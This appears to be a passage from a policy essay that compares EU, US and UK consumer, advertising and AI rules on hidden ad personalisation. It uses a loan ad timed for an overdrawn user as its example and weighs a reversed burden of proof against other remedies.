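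In the UK, as in the EU, a regulator has to show that a practice was misleading or aggressive, or fell short of professional diligence, and that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision. But the UK's list of what can make people vulnerable includes "the circumstances they are in", which need not be grave. If a practice particularly affects a vulnerable group and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the regulator considers its effect on an average member of that group.

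As written, this fits the loan ad better than any EU consumer rule now in force. The regulator could judge the ad by how it affects people who have just gone overdrawn, without proving that the lender knew about this woman's account. The lender could hardly deny that it's foreseeable that people short of money respond to loan ads. But the regulator would still have to show that timing the ad this way fell below the standard of an honest trader, and it might never learn about the timing.

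Lenders must also follow the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. The duty does not cover the platform, which made the decisive choice.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the UK's advertising code, which applies to the ads themselves. An ad must be obviously identifiable as an ad, must not mislead and must show a sense of responsibility to consumers and society. Gambling ads must not exploit the susceptibilities of vulnerable people. The ASA doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. It can't impose fines, but it can have an ad withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to other regulators.

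The code works well against a loan ad that makes borrowing look trivial, but a responsible-looking ad that keeps appearing when the viewer is vulnerable is unlikely to prompt a complaint.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Must a regulator prove harm? | Does hiding the personalisation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI distorts behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, significant harm, actual or likely | Yes, as evidence of manipulation |
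| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | AI distorts behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Yes, significant harm, actual or likely | Not directly |
| EU Digital Services Act | A missing label or explanation, or profiled ads that target minors or use sensitive data | No | Yes for labels and explanations; the bans apply either way |
| EU data protection law | Profiling without a legal ground or proper information | No, but a person claiming compensation must prove damage | Yes, because consent must be informed |
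| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An unfair practice is likely to change a consumer's decision | No | Yes if the ad is disguised; unclear if only the reason for it is hidden |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposal, not law) | As above, plus manipulative interfaces and wider bans on profiled ads | No for ads; likely harm for personalised prices | Much as above; Article 12 would apply either way |
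| US deception rule | A claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important | No | Only if it makes something else misleading |
| US unfairness rule | An injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Yes, substantial injury, actual or likely | Yes, because hidden tactics are harder to avoid |
| New York pricing law | A personalised price without the required notice | No | Yes, leaving out the notice is the violation |
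| Utah mental health chatbot law | An unmarked ad, or an ad based on what the user wrote | No | Yes for unmarked ads; using her words is illegal either way |
| UK 2024 consumer law | An unfair practice is likely to change a consumer's decision | No | As under the EU directive |
| UK advertising code | A misleading, irresponsible or disguised ad | No | Yes if the ad is disguised |

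## Should undisclosed personalisation be treated as manipulation in itself?

Under most of these rules, a regulator must prove something about what the loan ad did before it can act against it. One proposal would reverse the burden of proof for hidden personalisation. If a trader personalised an ad without telling the recipient that it had done so and on what basis, the law would presume manipulation unless the trader showed otherwise.

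Personalising an ad includes choosing when to show it, so a platform that picks 11.40 pm because of what someone has been reading would have to disclose that. A trader that didn't disclose could still defend itself, for instance with evidence that people who borrowed at night regretted it no more often than people who borrowed at noon. The proposal therefore determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if nobody does, but leaves open the philosophers' dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

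The closest published proposal comes from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups funded mostly by charitable foundations. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026), in *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, propose a "presumption of unfairness" wherever a company uses profiling, personalisation or opaque optimisation. Disclosing the personalisation wouldn't lift this presumption. The company would have to assess how its design affects behaviour and show that the system is necessary, fair and safe. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* proposes a milder version, in which the burden of showing compliance would fall on traders only when manipulation is plausible.

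BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), an EU co-funded position paper, proposes that once a consumer presents indications of an unfair practice, the business should have to prove that it complied. The Commission consulted on reversing the burden of proof, according to Osborne Clarke, but the article on personalised ads in its November 2026 proposal relies on bans.

### Why presume manipulation?

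Disguised advertising is already illegal in the EU, the US and the UK. Someone who mistakes an ad for a friend's recommendation doesn't allow for the seller's interest. Undisclosed personalisation arguably prevents the same kind of caution, because a woman who thinks everyone is seeing the same loan ad doesn't allow for the possibility that a system picked her as likely to give in. If the law bans disguised ads without requiring proof that anyone lost money, regulators should at least be suspicious of undisclosed personalisation.

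The comparison is only partly right. The overdrawn woman can see that the loan ad is an ad, so she remains sceptical of the lender, but she loses the chance to compare, complain or prove anything.

Physical shops don't have to reveal why they put a product on a particular shelf. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, argues in *Navigating the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that the same should hold online. But every customer can see the same shelf, and so can a journalist. A good shop assistant is a harder example for supporters of the presumption, because he tailors his pitch to each customer without saying so. The customer can see him assessing her, though, and he knows only what she shows him, not which web pages she has read in private.

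A better argument is that only the trader can find out why it showed an ad. BEUC gives the example of a website that claims high demand for a product to hurry customers. A consumer can take a screenshot of the claim but can't check whether it is true. EU consumer law already lets courts ease the burden of proof for factual claims. The revised Product Liability Directive does the same when a product is too complex for the injured person to prove her case. In a 2026 policy brief, the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, also calls for reversing the burden of proof, because companies may hide unfair practices in the architecture of their services.

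BEUC's version would help least where a company hides the personalisation best. The overdrawn woman has a screenshot of an ordinary loan ad, which doesn't indicate anything. Making non-disclosure the trigger would avoid this problem, but she would still have to show that somebody had personalised the ad for her. The rule could work only if a missing notice were enough to require the trader to show either that it hadn't personalised the ad or that the ad wasn't manipulative.

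It also matters which trader has to answer. The lender supplied an ad and a bid, and may know no more than she does about why she saw the ad. The platform has the logs, but its engineers may struggle to name a single basis, as with the three signals that together raised her predicted chance of clicking. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would define "trader" to include developers of recommender systems and other intermediaries, which would put the burden on the company best able to meet it.

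Proving manipulation one case at a time is also slow. In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek (2025) counts four Commission investigations into TikTok since 2024. By November 2025, only the investigation into a scheme that paid users for screen time had reached a final decision. By comparison, advertisers in the AdLlama trial created about 640,000 ad variations in ten weeks.

Goutbeek, of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, concludes that the EU should ban harmful practices outright, and his evidence supports that better than it supports a presumption. Companies can also fight a presumption in court, and hearing 640,000 defences is as impossible for judges as hearing 640,000 accusations. A presumption would save time only if a platform could defend its whole system at once and one ruling counted in later cases. BEUC proposes something like the second condition,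 under which a trader couldn't argue that a practice was fair once a court or authority in that country had found it illegal. But with an optimiser, it may be hard to say what counts as the same practice, since next month's model will combine the signals differently.

The last argument is that companies would avoid targeting people for reasons they had to state. Few lenders would want to print "because you seem to be overdrawn" under an ad. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 74% of consumers already believed that companies had misused their data or used it unfairly to personalise offers.

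This deterrent could work even on a shameless company, because a notice that put people off would lower the ad's predicted click rate. At 11.40 pm the loan ad is worth 7.5 cents and the shoe ad 6, so the loan ad would lose if the notice cut the woman's chance of clicking from 1.5% to below 1.2%. To do that, the notice would have to undo more than three fifths of the half-percentage-point rise caused by her bad evening. The warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested removed only about a quarter of the advantage of tailoring. A similar effect here would lower her chance to about 1.4%, and she would still see the loan ad.

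A notice that named her overdraft might do more, but a company would have every reason to write "based on your recent activity" instead.

### What critics say, and how well it holds up

Nearly every ad on a large platform depends on data about the person who sees it, so a law that presumed undisclosed personalisation to be manipulative would apply that presumption even to an ad for running shoes. If, for example, 20 of every 1,000 undisclosed campaigns exploited a weakness, the presumption would be false for the other 980.

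That can still be defensible if one side can settle the question far more cheaply than the other. If an outside investigation cost €500,000 per campaign and a platform could answer from its own records for €5,000, checking all 1,000 campaigns would cost €500 million from outside and €5 million from inside. These figures are invented, but the difference is real because an outside investigator has to recruit hundreds of indebted volunteers, while the platform can search logs it already has.

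Calling the shoe shop a manipulator is harder to defend. A shop that leaves out a required notice has broken a disclosure rule. New York's pricing law treats sellers this way, and an advertising law could do the same for ordinary products.

Critics can also point out that people ignore notices, and the experiments with warnings and chatbot labels give some support for this. They can also draw on Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, who argue that disclosure and individual vigilance can't counter manipulation built into a system. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the November proposal will repeat what happened with cookie banners, when companies made it tiresome to refuse and critics then blamed the law.

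Even if the woman ignores a notice, other people could use it as evidence. If one viewer in a thousand sent the notice to a journalist or a debt charity, a campaign with two million viewers would produce 2,000 reports. The reports would be useful only if the notice were specific.

Disclosure might even protect an exploitative company. Suppose the bookmaker writes, "You're getting this free bet because you used to bet every Friday." The presumption wouldn't apply, because the message is honest, but it would still tempt a man who is trying to stop. A regulator could still prove manipulation in the ordinary way, but the bookmaker could now argue that the man knew why he got the offer. Domínguez de Olazábal similarly worries that companies could use off switches for addictive features to defend manipulative design. The presumption would need a separate ban alongside it for cases in which disclosure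 doesn't help.

Industry groups have concentrated on another problem: a company may have to find out who is vulnerable in order to protect them. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) sets this out in most detail. It was published by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy think tank funded by a law firm and corporate members. CIPL argues that because illness, addiction and money trouble come and go, a cautious company might keep collecting or inferring sensitive facts about everyone, and might avoid privacy-protecting technology that would stop it from checking.

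IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's member-funded trade association, goes further. In *The Digital Fairness Act and the EU's Simplification Paradox*, published on its website, Talavera de la Esperanza (2025) argues that companies can't lawfully detect "negative mental states" without explicit consent, so a rule about them would be impossible to follow and amount to a "de facto ban on personalised advertising". Her argument is strong for health data. But she also counts people's financial situation as specially protected data, and debt isn't one of the GDPR's special categories. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports that many people at a round table it held in September shared the concern about collecting more sensitive data.

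This is a serious objection to any rule that makes a company liable whenever an ad reaches someone vulnerable. It has less force against a presumption that undisclosed personalisation is manipulative, because a platform can tell a woman which data it used without working out whether she is in debt. The difficulty returns if the platform doesn't disclose this and then has to show that its loan ads don't exploit people in debt, because it needs to know how some of those people responded to the ads. Paid volunteers could supply that information, so the platform wouldn't have to profile everyone else. Its optimiser may already be responding to signs of debt in people's data, even if nobody at the company has labelled them that way.

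CIPL's position is also closer to the proposal than its criticism suggests. It recommends that the Commission clarify which practices are unfair, and its examples include personalisation that is deceptive or that intentionally bypasses what the user wants. But the word "intentionally" would exclude most of what an optimiser does.

Useful offers might also disappear. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another technology trade association, predicts that reversing the burden of proof would lead to defensive over-compliance. A platform might stop showing loan ads at night, even to people whose banks would charge them more. The maker of prams for twins might lose its only affordable way to find parents. Talavera de la Esperanza warns against overburdening small and medium-sized firms in particular.

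Requiring the platform to write the notices and defend the system would remove much of the cost to small firms, and it is reasonable because the platform chose the audience. Over-compliance is harder to prevent, because dropping a useful ad costs a platform very little compared with losing a case, and consumers don't complain about offers they never saw.

Finally, existing law may be enough. CCIA Europe says the EU already has around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and should enforce those laws before adding more. In a survey of 10,500 Europeans that it commissioned, 77% said that in the previous year they had disabled cookies, and 76% that they had cancelled paid services they found deceptive. But people can take such steps only against practices they know about, so the survey doesn't show that anyone could have resisted an ad secretly timed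 for when they were overdrawn.

The European Commission's October 2026 study of online advertising found gaps in EU law, and Busch and colleagues also conclude that no EU law provides a complete framework for problematic personalisation. Neither finding shows how much harm the gaps allow. BEUC cites a Commission estimate that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, but this covers many practices besides hidden personalisation. A regulator could also challenge something like the loan ad under the present rules, and a win would weaken the argument for a new rule.

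### Other ways to deal with the loan ad

| Remedy | Effect on the ad at 11.40 pm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption that a notice can lift | The ad may continue with a notice | Notices on nearly every online ad |
| Ban on using certain traits or states | Stops deliberate use of overdrafts, but may miss an optimiser | Uncertainty about who counts as vulnerable |
| Personalisation off by default | Her browsing no longer affects it, but she may see it anyway | Less relevant ads and less income for free services |
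| Duty to test for harm | The ad stops if tests show that it exploits tiredness | Experiments and follow-up surveys |
| Limits on what systems may maximise | The shoe ad wins unless she has more real interest in a loan | Slow and imperfect measures of benefit |
| Duty of loyalty for assistants | No effect on Instagram, but it covers a chatbot's advice | Lost income from sponsored recommendations |

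Busch and colleagues recommend such a ban, covering personalised ads that exploit a consumer's vulnerabilities, including temporary ones such as fear and stress. Their support is unexpected because they wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies as well as regulators and universities. Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among the members that gave the project support or input. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want a similar ban that would cover fatigue, distress, addiction and financial pressure.

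Busch and colleagues admit that this will be difficult to separate from permissible persuasion. Their position also isn't entirely consistent. They would limit any ban on personalised pricing to minors because traders can't easily recognise other vulnerable people, but a passing fear would be at least as hard for a trader to recognise.

Whether a ban covered the loan ad would depend on the ban's wording. A ban on using financial distress to select ads would cover a lender that uploaded a list of overdrawn customers, but a platform could still truthfully say that overdrafts were not among its signals. A ban on ads that exploit financial distress could cover the platform as well, but the regulator would again have to prove exploitation.

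Turning personalisation off by default would avoid arguments about what a system had inferred. BEUC wants businesses to do this for personalised offers, and asks policymakers to consider banning personalised advertising. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would require the unpersonalised version of a service to work just as well. Busch and colleagues prefer to let people opt out through a standard "privacy button", and would consider requiring an opt-in only for riskier practices such as personalised prices. A button would burden businesses less, but the overdrawn woman doesn't know she has a reason to press it.

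Even if the setting is off by default, she might still see the loan ad. Suppose that across all users, 1% click on the shoe ad and 0.6% on the loan ad. If the platform can use only these averages, the shoe ad is worth 2 cents and the loan ad 3 cents, so the loan ad wins at every hour because the lender bids more. She saw the shoe ad on ordinary afternoons only because the platform knew she liked running. Nobody would be exploiting her overdraft in particular, but she might see more loan ads than before. Having the setting off by default would also make ads less useful to people who are glad to see them.

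Under a duty to test, companies would have to look for the problem directly. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want companies to assess how their designs affect behaviour, keep records of their experiments, and give regulators access. For the loan ad, the platform could run the noon-or-night experiment on people whose predicted click rate jumps late at night, then ask those who clicked whether they regretted it.

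The study needn't be large. If 20% of the noon group and 47% of the night group regretted clicking, as in the earlier example, it would need about 44 answers per group, by the sample-size formula. Detecting a much smaller gap, 20% versus 25%, would take about 1,100 per group. The platform could get that many clicks from about a hundred thousand displays, though it would need several times as many displays if most people ignored the survey.

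The company would still be testing itself, and it could choose an easy comparison or ask about regret too soon. A regulator would therefore have to approve the test's design before the results came in. It would also have to decide how much extra regret was too much, because some borrowers will always regret a loan.

Limits on what a system may maximise would change how it values each ad. In the earlier example, the woman's chance of a click she would stand by was 0.8% both in the afternoon and at night. If the system counted only those clicks, the loan ad would be worth 4 cents at either time, and she would see the shoe ad instead. If she really had more use for a loan, and this chance rose to 1.3%, the loan ad would be worth 6.5 cents and she would see it. This is the only remedy in the table that would automatically favour useful loan ads over harmful ones.

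But no platform can observe such clicks, so it would have to use substitutes, such as whether people repaid on time, renewed the loan repeatedly or complained. These signals arrive months later, and a borrower may repay on time by skipping meals. A crude limit based on them would at least stop a platform from training loan ads on clicks alone. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat don't propose such a limit, but they would make companies disclose what their recommender systems optimise for, which a regulator would need to know to enforce any limit.

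Chatbots raise a different problem, because people ask them for advice. Legal scholars including Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies trusted with personal data should owe people a duty of loyalty, something like the duty a lawyer owes a client. If an assistant with such a duty knew that the woman's own bank was cheaper, it couldn't recommend a payday lender in return for payment, or leave the bank out. A "Sponsored" label wouldn't excuse it, which is an advantage because labels achieved so little in the book experiment.

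The duty would be less clear for a loan ad underneath an unsponsored answer. The assistant's advice might be loyal while a separate ad system used the same conversation to sell her something worse. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the duty covered the whole company or only the answer.

### A narrower presumption

The case for presuming that all undisclosed personalisation is manipulative is weak, because the presumption would accuse too many harmless advertisers and let some harmful ones excuse themselves with a notice. But the platform does hold the evidence, and this supports a narrower presumption. It could cover only products whose faults take a long time to show, such as loans and gambling. Whichever company chose who saw the ad could be responsible for rebutting the presumption, and only test results would suffice. Other ads would need only an accurate explanation.

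Under this version, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the platform had detected the woman's overdraft. It would ask for the comparison of noon and night. If the comparison showed no extra regret, the ads could continue, and people who benefit from them would still see them. If the platform had never made the comparison, it would lose the case. Companies would have a strong reason to look for harmful patterns, whereas under some current rules it can be safer not to know. Lawmakers would still face hard choices about which products to include, since diet supplements and sessions with a medium can also be used to exploit people, as loans can.

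She would also need a way to recover the €40. To show that she lost it because of the timing, she would have to prove what she would have done at noon. BEUC proposes that once a court has found a practice unfair, it should presume that the practice caused the harm. It also points out that consumers rarely sue on their own over small sums, so a consumer organisation would probably have to bring the claim for her and the other borrowers together.
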